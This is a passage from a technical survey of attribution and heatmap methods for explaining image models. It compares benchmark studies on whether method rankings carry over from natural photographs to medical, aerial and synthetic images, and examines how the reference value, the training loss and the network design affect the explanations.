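| Output for an empty scene | Near object | Far object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −50.5 | −47.5 | −98 |
| 10 | −5.5 | −2.5 | −8 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The near object's value is always 3 lower than the far one's, but the heatmap changes a lot from row to row. The two objects are almost equally bright at 100, while the far object dominates at 0. CLEVR pictures contain 3 to 10 objects, so a network never learns in training what to output for an empty scene, and $E$ is largely arbitrary.

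*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a review of explanations for models that predict numbers, recommends choosing a reference value deliberately. In its example, two people bid 1,100 and 900 at an auction, and the higher bid sets the price. Relative to a price of 0, the bidders' Shapley values are 650 and 450. But a seller who would not accept less than 1,000 wants to know why the price is 100 above that minimum, and only the first bidder accounts for the difference.

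The distance to the nearest object poses the same problem, with a minimum in place of a maximum. To answer "Why 2 and not 5?", we can cap every output at 5, which gives the near object −3 and the far one 0. These values add up to the change in the predicted distance, so they also have a unit, such as metres.

This answer still omits the comparison between the objects. To output 2, the network has to rule out that the other object is nearer. Removing the far object doesn't test this, but moving it to distance 1 does, because the correct output then becomes 1. A program that draws scenes can easily produce such a picture, but producing one from KITTI's street footage is much harder.

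Deletion scoring also needs to change. A class probability should fall as the evidence is removed, but here the output rises from 2 to 5 when the near object is removed. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, notes that hiding important features can raise or lower a predicted number, and measures the absolute difference from the original prediction.

### Turning a quantity into classes

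Zhai and colleagues sorted VTAB's distances and angles into ranges, and the limits of those ranges affect the explanation. In the scene with objects at 2 and 5, only the near object can make the class "closer than 3" true, so it gets 1 and the far object gets 0. If the class for the same scene is "closer than 6", either object is enough, so each gets 1/2.

Dividing distances into classes also discards their order. A heatmap for "3 to 6" mixes evidence that the object is not nearer with evidence that it is not farther. Explaining the difference between the scores of neighbouring classes, as with the husky and the shih-tzu, would separate the two.

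Letzgus and colleagues object that explaining whether a price exceeds 1,000 does not explain the price, because many different functions cross 1,000 at the same point. They illustrate this with two networks trained on about 20,000 photographs of faces, one to predict age and the other to predict only whether a person was over 50. For a 96-year-old, all the facial features contributed to the difference between the predicted age and a reference age of 10, but mainly the area around the eyes contributed to the difference from 80. The classifier has a single threshold, so it cannot give both explanations.

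Three hand-picked faces illustrate how the method works but don't show that its heatmaps are right. The researchers' test on five small tables of numbers is better evidence because they could compute Shapley values to compare against. The error of their adapted version of LRP was more than 22 per cent lower than that of LRP scores simply rescaled to the new reference.

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) shows a similar dependence on the reference, using altered pictures instead of heatmaps. Starting from a face with an age of 20, one algorithm smoothed the skin to lower the age to 10, but darkened the skin and added texture to raise it to 40.

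### Orientation and other angles

Each picture in the dSprites orientation task has only one shape. When that shape is a heart, the evidence for its angle is in the outline, specifically the position of the tip relative to the two lobes. The centre of the heart is white at every angle. If the whole shape counts as the correct region, a heatmap that highlights only the centre would get a perfect score in the pointing game without showing anything that reveals the angle.

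dSprites also contains squares and ellipses. An ideal square looks the same after a quarter turn, and an ellipse after a half turn, so the outline leaves several angles possible. If a network still prefers one of them, it must be using something else, perhaps tiny differences in how the program drew the edges.

Networks that output an angle as a number have a different difficulty, because 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction. Designers therefore often let the network output two numbers, $z=(z_{\sin},z_{\cos})$, and read the angle $\theta$ from the direction of $z$. The length of $z$ has no effect on the angle. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, show that methods applied to the two raw numbers can highlight pixels that change only the length. Their correction keeps only the part of the gradient that turns $z$:

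$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{\|z\|^2}\left(z_{\cos}\frac{\partial z_{\sin}}{\partial x_i}-z_{\sin}\frac{\partial z_{\cos}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

In the researchers' test images, one half determined the direction and the other half only the length. A Grad-CAM variant without the correction put about half its attribution on the irrelevant half, and 72 per cent when the task was a direction in three-dimensional space. With the correction, it put almost none there. But the researchers had designed the network to expose this fault by giving each half a separate branch. When one network processed both halves together, the corrected and uncorrected Grad-CAM maps differed by less than one percentage point.

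A second fault remains even if the network fixes the length of $z$ at 1. Grad-CAM explains a single score, and one common choice is the sum of the outputs, $\sin\theta+\cos\theta$. Its rate of change, $\cos\theta-\sin\theta$, is 0 at 45° and 225°, so at those angles the heatmap misses pixels that change the predicted angle. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that every fixed smooth score has angles where this happens.

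Results on real images are mixed. In a gaze-prediction task, deleting the 10 per cent of pixels that the corrected Grad-CAM ranked highest moved the predicted gaze by 6.5 degrees, compared with 4.5 degrees for the sum. When networks predicted the time of day from pictures of plants, the correction improved Grad-CAM's deletion result on two networks and worsened it on two others.

### Putting a relation into words

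If a classifier checks whether a green square is left of a blue one, a heatmap can highlight both squares. The same heatmap would fit a classifier that only checks whether both colours are present. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, therefore use the heatmap as a starting point for a verbal rule:

1. LIME selects the most important cells of a grid laid over the picture.
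2. A program records their colours and their relations, such as "left of".
3. The program swaps two cells at a time and runs the classifier on each new picture.
4. A rule-learning program looks for a logical rule that separates the pictures the classifier accepts from those it rejects.

Seven pictures were enough to produce the correct rule for a network trained on the green-and-blue task. Swapping tests the relation directly, because both squares stay in the picture and no fill value is needed. But the rule can include only colours and relations that the researchers listed in advance, and other rules could fit the seven pictures equally well.

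Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, build rules from parts that a network has learned to detect. In their example, a spout to the right of a handle distinguishes a teapot from a vase. They point out that this rule works only for teapots facing right, so a rule can fit a group of pictures without defining the object.

### Citing the cells of a table

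When a model that accepts both pictures and text answers a counting question in words, a heatmap has to rank the words of the question alongside parts of the picture. In one example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly counted two dogs. Two existing attribution methods ranked no part of the picture among the ten most important inputs, and many of those places went to option letters and punctuation. The paper's own method put seven patches of the picture in the top ten. High scores for words aren't necessarily mistakes, since the model also needs the question, but a heatmap that highlights no dogs can't help a reader check how many the model counted.

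*VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) uses "attribution" to mean citation. It asks a model to name the table cells, such as B3, that support an answer. The model writes the citation itself, whereas a heatmap is a calculation of what influenced the model's output. Even a correct citation does not prove that the model used the cell.

The researchers used 200 tables in each of three formats. In one test, the models answered questions about the tables. In the other, they received each question with its correct answer and had to cite the cells it came from. The percentages below are averages over three wordings of the request and four open models with about 4 billion parameters (learned weights) each.

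| Format | Correct answers | Correct cells | Correct rows | Correct columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the table | 48.7 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 44.2 |
| Markdown (a table in plain text) | 55.1 | 25.6 | 71.6 | 30.0 |
| JSON (nested text) | 55.2 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 26.2 |

The models cited less accurately than they answered in every format, even though they already had the right answer. The two tests were separate, so the averages do not show how often a model answers correctly but cites wrongly. In pictures and Markdown, the models found the row more often than the column. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that a row often describes one person or product, while a column describes a more abstract property.

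Larger models did better, though the study included none of the strongest models now available. When told to reason step by step, a 32-billion-parameter model cited the right cells 70 per cent of the time for pictures and 59 per cent for Markdown, but only 1 per cent for JSON. The smaller models answered as many questions correctly from JSON as from Markdown, so they were probably finding much of the evidence but may have had trouble converting its place in the nested text into a coordinate such as B3.

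## Does the best method on one kind of image stay best on another?

Several large studies have compared attribution methods on more than one image dataset, and their conclusions conflict. Klein and colleagues write that rankings "typically generalize well" between datasets, while Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found that rankings often diverge. The two teams' numerical results differ less than their conclusions do. Both teams used ImageNet photographs and RESISC45 aerial pictures, so the choice of images can't fully explain the conflict.

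### LATEC: one ranking from many tests

Klein and colleagues ran their benchmark, LATEC, on ImageNet, RESISC45 and retinal scans made with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section. On each dataset, they tested 17 explanation methods on two CNNs and a vision transformer. They evaluated the methods with 20 scores, 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity, and used 50 images for each combination.

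The table shows the average rank of some methods on the faithfulness scores, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, and DeepLIFT SHAP does the same for DeepLIFT.

| Method | ImageNet | Retinal OCT | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 7 | 8 |
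| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Gradient | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Attention rollout | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Raw attention | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| Kernel SHAP | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| LIME | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| LRP | 13 | 10 | 13 |

Expected Gradients ranks first or joint first on all three datasets, so the best method stays best here. Its average position across the scores is still only fifth or sixth, because the scores rank the methods differently.

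The other methods' ranks change more between datasets. Grad-CAM drops from 6th on ImageNet to 10th on RESISC45, and raw attention rises from 12th on ImageNet to 7th on the retinal scans. Across all 17 methods, the Spearman correlation with the ImageNet ranking is about 0.5 for the retinal scans and 0.6 for RESISC45. When the methods are ranked by robustness score, the correlations are about 0.5 and 0.7. These figures are approximate because Klein and colleagues publish rounded averages.

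LATEC also covers volumes, such as three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which store a shape as a set of points in space. Klein and colleagues report substantial differences between these and flat images. The results for point clouds support this: the overall faithfulness ranking has a correlation of about −0.1 with the ranking on flat images, and LIME moves from last place to first. For volumes, the claim looks too strong. Grad-CAM does much worse there, producing blocky maps and dropping from an average rank of 8.0 to 12.8, but the overall ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the ranking on flat images.

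The results for volumes also probably contain an error. Three of the 11 faithfulness scores rank all 17 methods in the same order, and long stretches of that ranking follow the table's row order. Sorting software produces this pattern when values are tied or missing. Without those three scores, the correlation with flat images rises to about 0.7.

### Meta-Rank: 26 separate rankings

Duan and colleagues' benchmark, Meta-Rank, tests eight explanation methods on six CNNs and four datasets: ImageNet, RESISC45, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Places-365 (photographs of scenes). For each of 13 pairings of network and dataset, they removed pixels in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. They ranked the methods separately for each order, which gave 26 rankings. They call a correlation between two rankings strong above 0.8, moderate from 0.6 to 0.8, and weak below 0.6.

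| What differs between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

A method's ranking can change sharply even between two sets of everyday photographs. Guided backpropagation did very well on ImageNet with VGG-19 but came third from last on Food-101 with the same network design. Changing the network or the order of removal altered the rankings at least as much as changing the dataset did.

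Random error probably doesn't explain most of this. When Duan and colleagues compared copies of one network saved after 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training, the rankings were almost identical. They also repeated part of the test with ROAD's neighbour-based filling on two network-dataset pairs and again found no strong correlation.

Their bar is high, though. With eight methods, moving a single one from first place to fifth, while the next four each move up one, gives

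$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(4^2+4\cdot 1^2)}{8\,(8^2-1)}\approx0.76$$

which already fails to count as strong. By the same standard, the correlations from LATEC would be weak for the retinal scans and moderate for RESISC45. What one team describes as good generalisation, the other would describe as inconsistency.

Duan and colleagues also combine their 26 rankings into one leaderboard. If method $p$ beats method $q$ in a share $P$ of the cases, the difference between their final scores $\kappa$ should be

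$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

and the final scores are those that satisfy these equations for all pairs of methods. Gradient times input leads with 2.32, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. A gap of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56 per cent of the cases, so first and second place are nearly tied. Deconvolution is far behind the rest with −3.97.

This leaderboard is surprisingly close to LATEC's, even though the two benchmarks support opposite conclusions. Of the six methods that appear in both, the same three rank highest. On flat images, LATEC's faithfulness scores put gradient times input first among the six, with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT tied for second. The correlation over all six is 0.8, but six methods are too few for a firm conclusion.

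### Eight datasets of small and large pictures

In a third study, *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) agree with Duan and colleagues. They used eight datasets, from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet, with 256 correctly classified pictures from each, and concluded that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another.

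The clearest example is the comparison between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, a slower method built on it. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP does better on 60 to 80 per cent of the pictures by most scores. On CIFAR-10 the two are much closer, and on MNIST DeepLIFT does better on most pictures by almost every score. A user who chose DeepSHAP because of its ImageNet results would get worse explanations on MNIST, and they would take longer to compute.

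However, Gevaert and colleagues changed the network along with the images, using a small CNN for MNIST, a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer one for ImageNet. MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, allow a cleaner comparison because the image size and network design are the same. On MNIST, most methods beat a random heatmap on nearly every score, but on FashionMNIST the Grad-CAM family, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and SmoothGrad do significantly worse than the other methods.

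Even whether a method passes the random-weights test depends on the images. XRAI's inventors had run the test only on MNIST, where Gevaert and colleagues confirm that XRAI passes. It fails on several of their other datasets, as it did when Arun and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays.

Results differed much less across ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365, the three sets of large photographs. On all three, coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME did best on some scores, while fine-grained methods such as DeepLIFT did best on others.

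Gevaert and colleagues also checked whether each score ranks the methods similarly from one picture to the next within a dataset. They used Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 if the order is the same for every picture and 0 if it is random. It was low for most scores. The best method on ImageNet is therefore only the best on average, and a different method often scores higher on an individual photograph.

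### From photographs to medical scans

Kowsar and colleagues compare natural and medical images most directly. They tested 11 explanation methods on ImageNet and on ten datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The models were a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP's image encoder, also a transformer. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the methods on six scores and averaged the ranks.

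Grad-CAM changes rank the most. On ResNet-50, it has the best average rank of any method on ImageNet (2.67) and the worst on CT scans of organs (7.78). One can calculate the rank transfer for the whole list by turning each method's average ranks into places, with ties sharing a place, and squaring the difference $d$ between its two places. "IG" stands for Integrated Gradients, which has several variants here.

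| Method | Average rank, ImageNet | Average rank, CT | Place, ImageNet | Place, CT | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 1 | 11 | 100 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 2 | 10 | 64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.50 | 5.39 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| IG | 5.50 | 6.06 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 6.00 | 6.17 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| IG-IDGI | 6.33 | 6.22 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
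| Blur IG | 6.50 | 4.83 | 8 | 1.5 | 42.25 |
| Guided IG | 7.17 | 5.78 | 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Gradient | 8.50 | 4.83 | 10 | 1.5 | 72.25 |
| Random-direction IG | 10.33 | 6.50 | 11 | 9 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 307. With $n=11$ methods,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\cdot307}{11\cdot120}\approx-0.40$$

For ViT-Base, the squared rank differences add up to 175.5, which gives a rank correlation of 0.20. Grad-CAM ranks first on both ImageNet and CT. The order of methods therefore carries over weakly on ViT-Base, while it partly reverses on the other network.

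CT is the worst case, however. The same calculation for all five medical groups gives these correlations with ImageNet:

| Medical images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Retina | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Microscopy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Skin | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ultrasound | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The average is slightly below 0.2. The other two networks do not support the idea that the 0.7 for skin arises because pictures of skin lesions look more like ordinary photographs than CT slices do. Correlations between random orders of 11 methods scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$, so neither −0.4 nor 0.2 is clearly different from no relation. The table is evidence against strong transfer, since 14 of the 15 values are 0.5 or less.

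### How far to trust those ranks

Inconsistencies in the overall ranks make these ranks less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Kowsar and colleagues list overall ranks as high as 12 for only 11 methods. No method ranks second or third on ViT-Base, and none ranks third or fourth on CLIP. They may have removed some methods after ranking them.

The detailed tables in the supplement don't match the main results either. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the main results give Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67, but the supplement gives 4.50, which matches the scores printed beside it. Recalculating the correlation between ImageNet and CT with the supplement's ranks gives about −0.1 for ResNet-50 and −0.3 for ViT-Base. The ViT-Base correlation changes from positive to negative, so the contrast between the two networks disappears.

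Some of the scores look faulty. Two of the six are the performance information curves, which start from a blurred picture. One uses confidence and the other accuracy, so they should differ, but Kowsar and colleagues print identical values for both throughout, in effect counting one score twice. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, this score is 0.500 on all ten medical datasets, with almost no variation between images. A score that hardly changes with the image cannot measure the quality of a heatmap. According to the supplement, ResNet-50 also assigned practically every image in two of the datasets to the same class.

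The comparison also counts one method twice on the two ImageNet transformers. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it passes gradients through ReLU, which these transformers do not use, so the two methods have identical insertion and deletion scores.

Grad-CAM still ranks worse on CT than on ImageNet after these corrections. With the supplement's ranks, it goes from 4.5 on ImageNet to 8.1 on CT, or from 5.2 to 7.9 if the duplicated score is counted once. The insertion score alone also shows the drop, since Grad-CAM has the best score on ImageNet, 0.630, and the worst of all 11 methods on two of the three CT datasets. These results don't explain why ResNet-50 is affected more than the transformers.

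### Does averaging explain the conflict?

LATEC's figures average over three networks and many scores, and averaging makes rankings look more stable. Suppose any two single rankings have a correlation of $r$, whether they come from the same dataset or not. If one averages $k$ rankings on each dataset, the two averages have a correlation of roughly

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r=0.3$ and $k=3$, this is 0.56. A paper could therefore use the same results to argue either that rankings are inconsistent or that they carry over.

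Averaging the ranks from Kowsar and colleagues over all three networks and all five medical groups puts Grad-CAM first on both ImageNet and medical images, and random-direction IG last on both. The best method stays best, as in LATEC. Averaging also raises the correlation between the full ImageNet and medical rankings from slightly under 0.2 to 0.3. But the average is of little use to a hospital that runs a ResNet-50 on CT scans, because Grad-CAM came last in that setting.

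Averaging explains only part of the gap, since 0.3 is still well below LATEC's 0.5 and 0.6. The choice of methods explains more of it. LATEC includes LIME and Kernel SHAP, which have poor faithfulness scores on all three image datasets. Because they always rank near the bottom, they raise the correlation without helping anyone choose among the other methods. Without them, LATEC's correlation between ImageNet and the retinal scans drops from 0.5 to about 0.2, and its correlation between ImageNet and RESISC45 drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Kowsar and colleagues tested LIME or Kernel SHAP.

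Near-ties can also make rankings change. On CT with ResNet-50, ten of the 11 average ranks lie between 4.83 and 6.67, so a small change in one score can move a method several places. In LATEC, the standard errors of the faithfulness averages are mostly between one and two places, and several neighbouring methods are closer together than that. But near-ties can't explain a method going from first to last. In Meta-Rank, the rankings are stable across different stages of training, which suggests that near-ties are not the main cause there.

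### Small images and stuck scores

MedMNIST's standard images are 28 by 28 pixels. Kowsar and colleagues enlarged them to 224 by 224, so each original pixel covers an 8 by 8 block. Their occlusion window is 10 by 10, which hides little more than one original pixel. On an ImageNet photograph, the same window can hide an eye. A poor result for occlusion on CT images may therefore be due more to the enlargement than to the anatomy.

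OCTMNIST, one of the ten datasets, helps to test this explanation because it is a shrunken version of the retinal collection that Klein and colleagues used at a larger size. The supplement's method ranks for OCTMNIST and ImageNet have a correlation of −0.1 for ResNet-50 but 0.7 for both ViT-Base and CLIP. LATEC, which averages over three networks, gives 0.5 for the larger images. Small images alone therefore do not prevent ranks from transferring, and the two studies are compatible here if we look at each network separately.

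The studies also handled unresponsive scores differently. Klein and colleagues adjusted a score's settings whenever its values bunched together or barely distinguished the methods. For the insertion score, for example, they set the blur strength to 5 on ImageNet, 40 on RESISC45 and 120 on the retinal scans. They finished these adjustments before ranking the methods, which reduces the risk of favouring one. Kowsar and colleagues describe no such adjustments, and their blurring score stayed at 0.500 on many medical datasets. An image already blurry from enlargement has little detail to lose, so the same blur may remove too little evidence to measure.

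Some of the apparent change in the methods may therefore be a change in how well the scores work. But if the scores use different settings for each dataset, they no longer measure exactly the same thing, and only the order of the methods can be compared across datasets.

### Regions marked by people in eight datasets

All four studies leave out regions marked by people. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, put such regions at the centre. They assembled eight datasets in one format and compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE on two CNNs. They used IoU and the pointing game for localisation and the insertion score for faithfulness. The datasets include everyday photographs, CT slices and security X-rays:

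| Dataset | Question | Images | Marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI | Man or woman? | 5,000 | Drawn by annotators |
| Environment-XAI | Nature or city? | 5,000 | Drawn by annotators |
| Pet-XAI | Which breed? | 7,390 | The whole animal |
| Action-XAI | Which action? | 11,511 | The foreground |
| Object-XAI | Which object? | 4,318 | The foreground |
| Disease-XAI | Is there a lung nodule? | 5,250 | Agreed by radiologists |
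| Cancer-XAI | Is there a pancreatic tumour? | 361 | Outline checked by a radiologist |
| Security-XAI | Is there a prohibited item? | 17,654 | Box from security inspectors |

A common format makes it easy to run the same test on every dataset, but the marked regions aren't equivalent. The region is the whole animal in Pet-XAI, the nodule in Disease-XAI, and a box containing the item and its immediate surroundings in Security-XAI. Broad heatmaps should therefore have an advantage on pets and be at a disadvantage on nodules. Comparing how the methods rank avoids only some of this problem, because the size of the region can also change the ranking.

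Cancer-XAI has a more serious weakness because its 281 scans with a tumour come from one public collection and its 80 without come from another. A network might separate them by contrast or another trace of the scanner, without using the tumour. A faithful heatmap would then score badly. Disease-XAI is safer in this respect because Zhang and colleagues cut its negative examples from areas around the nodules.

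Six methods is also a small sample for measuring how well rankings transfer. With six methods, the correlation between two rankings must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

### The missing structured tasks

None of these five studies tests a structured task:

| Study | Natural images | Specialised images | Structured tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | ImageNet | Retinal OCT, RESISC45 | None |
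| Duan and colleagues | ImageNet, Food-101, Places-365 | RESISC45 | None |
| Gevaert and colleagues | Six sets of photographs, plus MNIST and FashionMNIST | None | None |
| Kowsar and colleagues | ImageNet | Ten medical datasets | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five sets of photographs | Lung and pancreas CT, security X-rays | None |

LATEC includes three-dimensional data, in the form of volumes and point clouds, but the networks still classify objects or diagnoses. It therefore does not test explanation methods on tasks such as counting objects or estimating distances.

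Rankings from separate studies are hard to compare because the studies differ in more than their images. CLEVR-XAI, the test by Arras and colleagues on drawn scenes, shares five methods with Meta-Rank, which uses real images. On CLEVR-XAI, LRP comes first of the five and gradient times input last. On Meta-Rank's leaderboard, gradient times input comes first and LRP fourth. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, but the images may not be the reason. CLEVR-XAI scores localisation and Meta-Rank scores faithfulness, the networks differ, and Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the known answers. Any of these differences could reverse the order of five methods.

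A fair test would use the same methods, scores and, as far as possible, network designs for all three groups of images. LATEC is a practical starting point because its code is public and all its faithfulness scores can be computed without a marked region. Adding CLEVR's counting task or dSprites would require training three networks per dataset and replacing the black fill that several of LATEC's scores use.

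## When results differ, is the cause the images, the model or the method?

Moving a test from ImageNet to chest X-rays changes the classifier as well as the images, because a network trained on ImageNet has no output for pneumonia. Researchers have to train a new network, often with fewer classes, fewer examples and a different image size. Each of these changes can affect how the explanation methods rank, even if the content of the images has no effect.

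A method can drop in rank without its heatmaps getting worse, because other methods may have improved. Its own score may also fall because the new network uses evidence that the test counts as an error, such as a chest tube.

### What changes along with the images

Most of these changes can also be made on photographs alone, which shows how much each one matters by itself.

| What changes | How it can reorder the methods | How to test it on photographs |
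|---|---|---|
| Network weights | The new network may use other evidence, or store the same evidence differently | Train several copies from different random starts |
| Accuracy | A poor classifier may have no clear evidence to highlight | Train on fewer examples |
| Fine-tuning | Training only the last layer and training all layers give different networks | Do both on the same photographs |
| Number of classes | With two classes, confidence on an empty picture stays near one half, which flattens deletion curves | Keep only a few ImageNet classes |
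| Resolution | A window of fixed size hides more or less of the evidence | Shrink the photographs, then enlarge them again |
| Fill value | The same colour can erase evidence in one domain and add some in another | Repeat the test with several fills |

Suppose shrinking ImageNet photographs to 28×28 pixels and enlarging them again moves Grad-CAM from first place to last. Low resolution alone could then explain a similar fall on small CT images, even if their medical content had no effect.

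### One network, two classification layers

Even a small part of the training can have a large effect. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained networks and trained only a new classification layer on top, using either cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, splits a total probability of 1 among the classes, while binary cross-entropy gives each class its own yes-or-no probability.

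The researchers scored the heatmaps by putting photographs of four different classes into a two-by-two grid and measuring what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's photograph. A uniform heatmap scores 25 per cent. The table shows the results for LRP on ResNet-50 networks with different pretraining.

| Pretraining | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
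| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

The photographs, the attribution method and nearly all the weights were the same in each row. Gairola and colleagues trace the difference to a freedom that cross-entropy leaves open. Adding the same quantity $h(x)$ to every class score does not change the probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{f_c(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+h(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

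Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as scores of 7 and 5. But a heatmap of a raw score also explains any amount added to every class score, and that amount may depend on grass or sky in the image. In one example, researchers built two classification layers that always give the same probabilities, yet the LRP maps for one scored 65.7 per cent and those for the other 11.9 per cent. With binary cross-entropy, scores can't all be raised without changing the probabilities, because doing so makes the wrong classes more probable.

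The lower-scoring map may still be correct, since the raw scores of the two layers do differ. A map that explains raw scores, as Simonyan and colleagues recommended, may therefore include a part that has no effect on the prediction. For gradient methods, explaining the difference between two class scores removes that part, because $h$ cancels out.

The choice of training loss can also change which method ranks first. Gairola and colleagues found that changing the loss on ordinary ResNet-50s greatly improved LRP but did not consistently improve Grad-CAM or gradient times input. Developers normally use cross-entropy for ImageNet and binary cross-entropy when an image can have several labels, as in the satellite collection BigEarthNet. Comparing results on these two datasets may therefore unintentionally involve a change of loss as well.

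### Decoding the patches of a vision transformer

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studied how far the network alone can change a heatmap. It tested patch decoding, a simple way to explain vision transformers. A transformer's classification layer normally takes only the class token as input. Patch decoding applies the same layer to each image patch's token and displays the resulting class scores as a map. It needs no gradients or altered images. For CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes, the score is the similarity between the patch and a caption such as "a photo of an elephant".

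People usually expect the elephant's patches to have the highest "elephant" scores. To check this, Schaffer and colleagues compared the average score on the object with the average on the background. If $M$ is the set of patches on the object and $s_j$ is the score of patch $j$, then

$$S_{\text{obj}}=\frac1{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}s_j,\qquad S_{\text{bg}}=\frac1{|M^c|}\sum_{j\notin M}s_j$$

where $M^c$ contains the other patches. An image counts as aligned if $S_{\text{obj}}>S_{\text{bg}}$. The researchers call a network aligned if at least 66.7 per cent of images are aligned, inverted if fewer than 33.3 per cent are, and unexplainable in between.

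The test used PartImageNet++, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. All the networks trained on pairs of pictures and captions were inverted. In the names below, B, S and L indicate the network's size, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Network | Accuracy | Aligned images |
|---|---|---|
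| ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16, trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| The same, trained with SAM | 92.4% | 6.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6% | 1.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 92.6% | 63.5% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Not reported | 2.0% |

ViT-B/16 and CLIP-B/16 have similar designs, but they differ in their training pictures and in how patch decoding scores them. The networks in the second and third rows are a closer comparison, because both learned from ImageNet's labels and are almost equally accurate. One was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that still work well when they are changed slightly, and nearly all of that network's maps are inverted. DeiT-B and DeiT-S, which differ mainly in size, also differ in whether their maps tend to be inverted.

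Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The four inverted classifiers stayed inverted when the researchers compared only the directions of the token vectors and ignored their lengths. CLIP's loss was not solely responsible either, because a similar network trained with SigLIP's loss was also inverted, with 22.5 per cent of images aligned.

An inverted map is still useful if readers know it is inverted. If only 2 per cent of images are aligned, reversing the colours gives a map that is right about the object nearly every time. In photographs, readers can spot the inversion from the outlines of the objects, but tissue slides or farmland may have no outlines to check against.

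The type of picture can affect the result even when the model's weights stay the same. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, photographs of animals were close to unexplainable, while photographs of other things were aligned. One layer earlier, animals were inverted and the rest were unexplainable. This is the study's clearest evidence that image content matters, because the same network processed both groups at the same resolution. It also shows a weakness of the three categories, since a network can be classed as unexplainable overall when it is aligned on some classes and inverted on others.

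Schaffer and colleagues varied the data deliberately. They generated 20 by 20 pixel images, each with a random 8 by 8 patch, the "object", on a background of noise. They then changed how strongly the object varied compared with the background and trained small transformers on the images.

| Variation of the object compared with the background | Classifiers | Networks trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
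| Much weaker | Mostly aligned | Mostly inverted |
| About equal | Mostly unexplainable | Mostly aligned |
| Much stronger | Mostly inverted | Mostly inverted |

These are only tendencies. The researchers trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. In one configuration, the three runs produced one aligned, one unexplainable and one inverted network. Researchers who train only one network per domain could mistake this kind of variation for an effect of the images.

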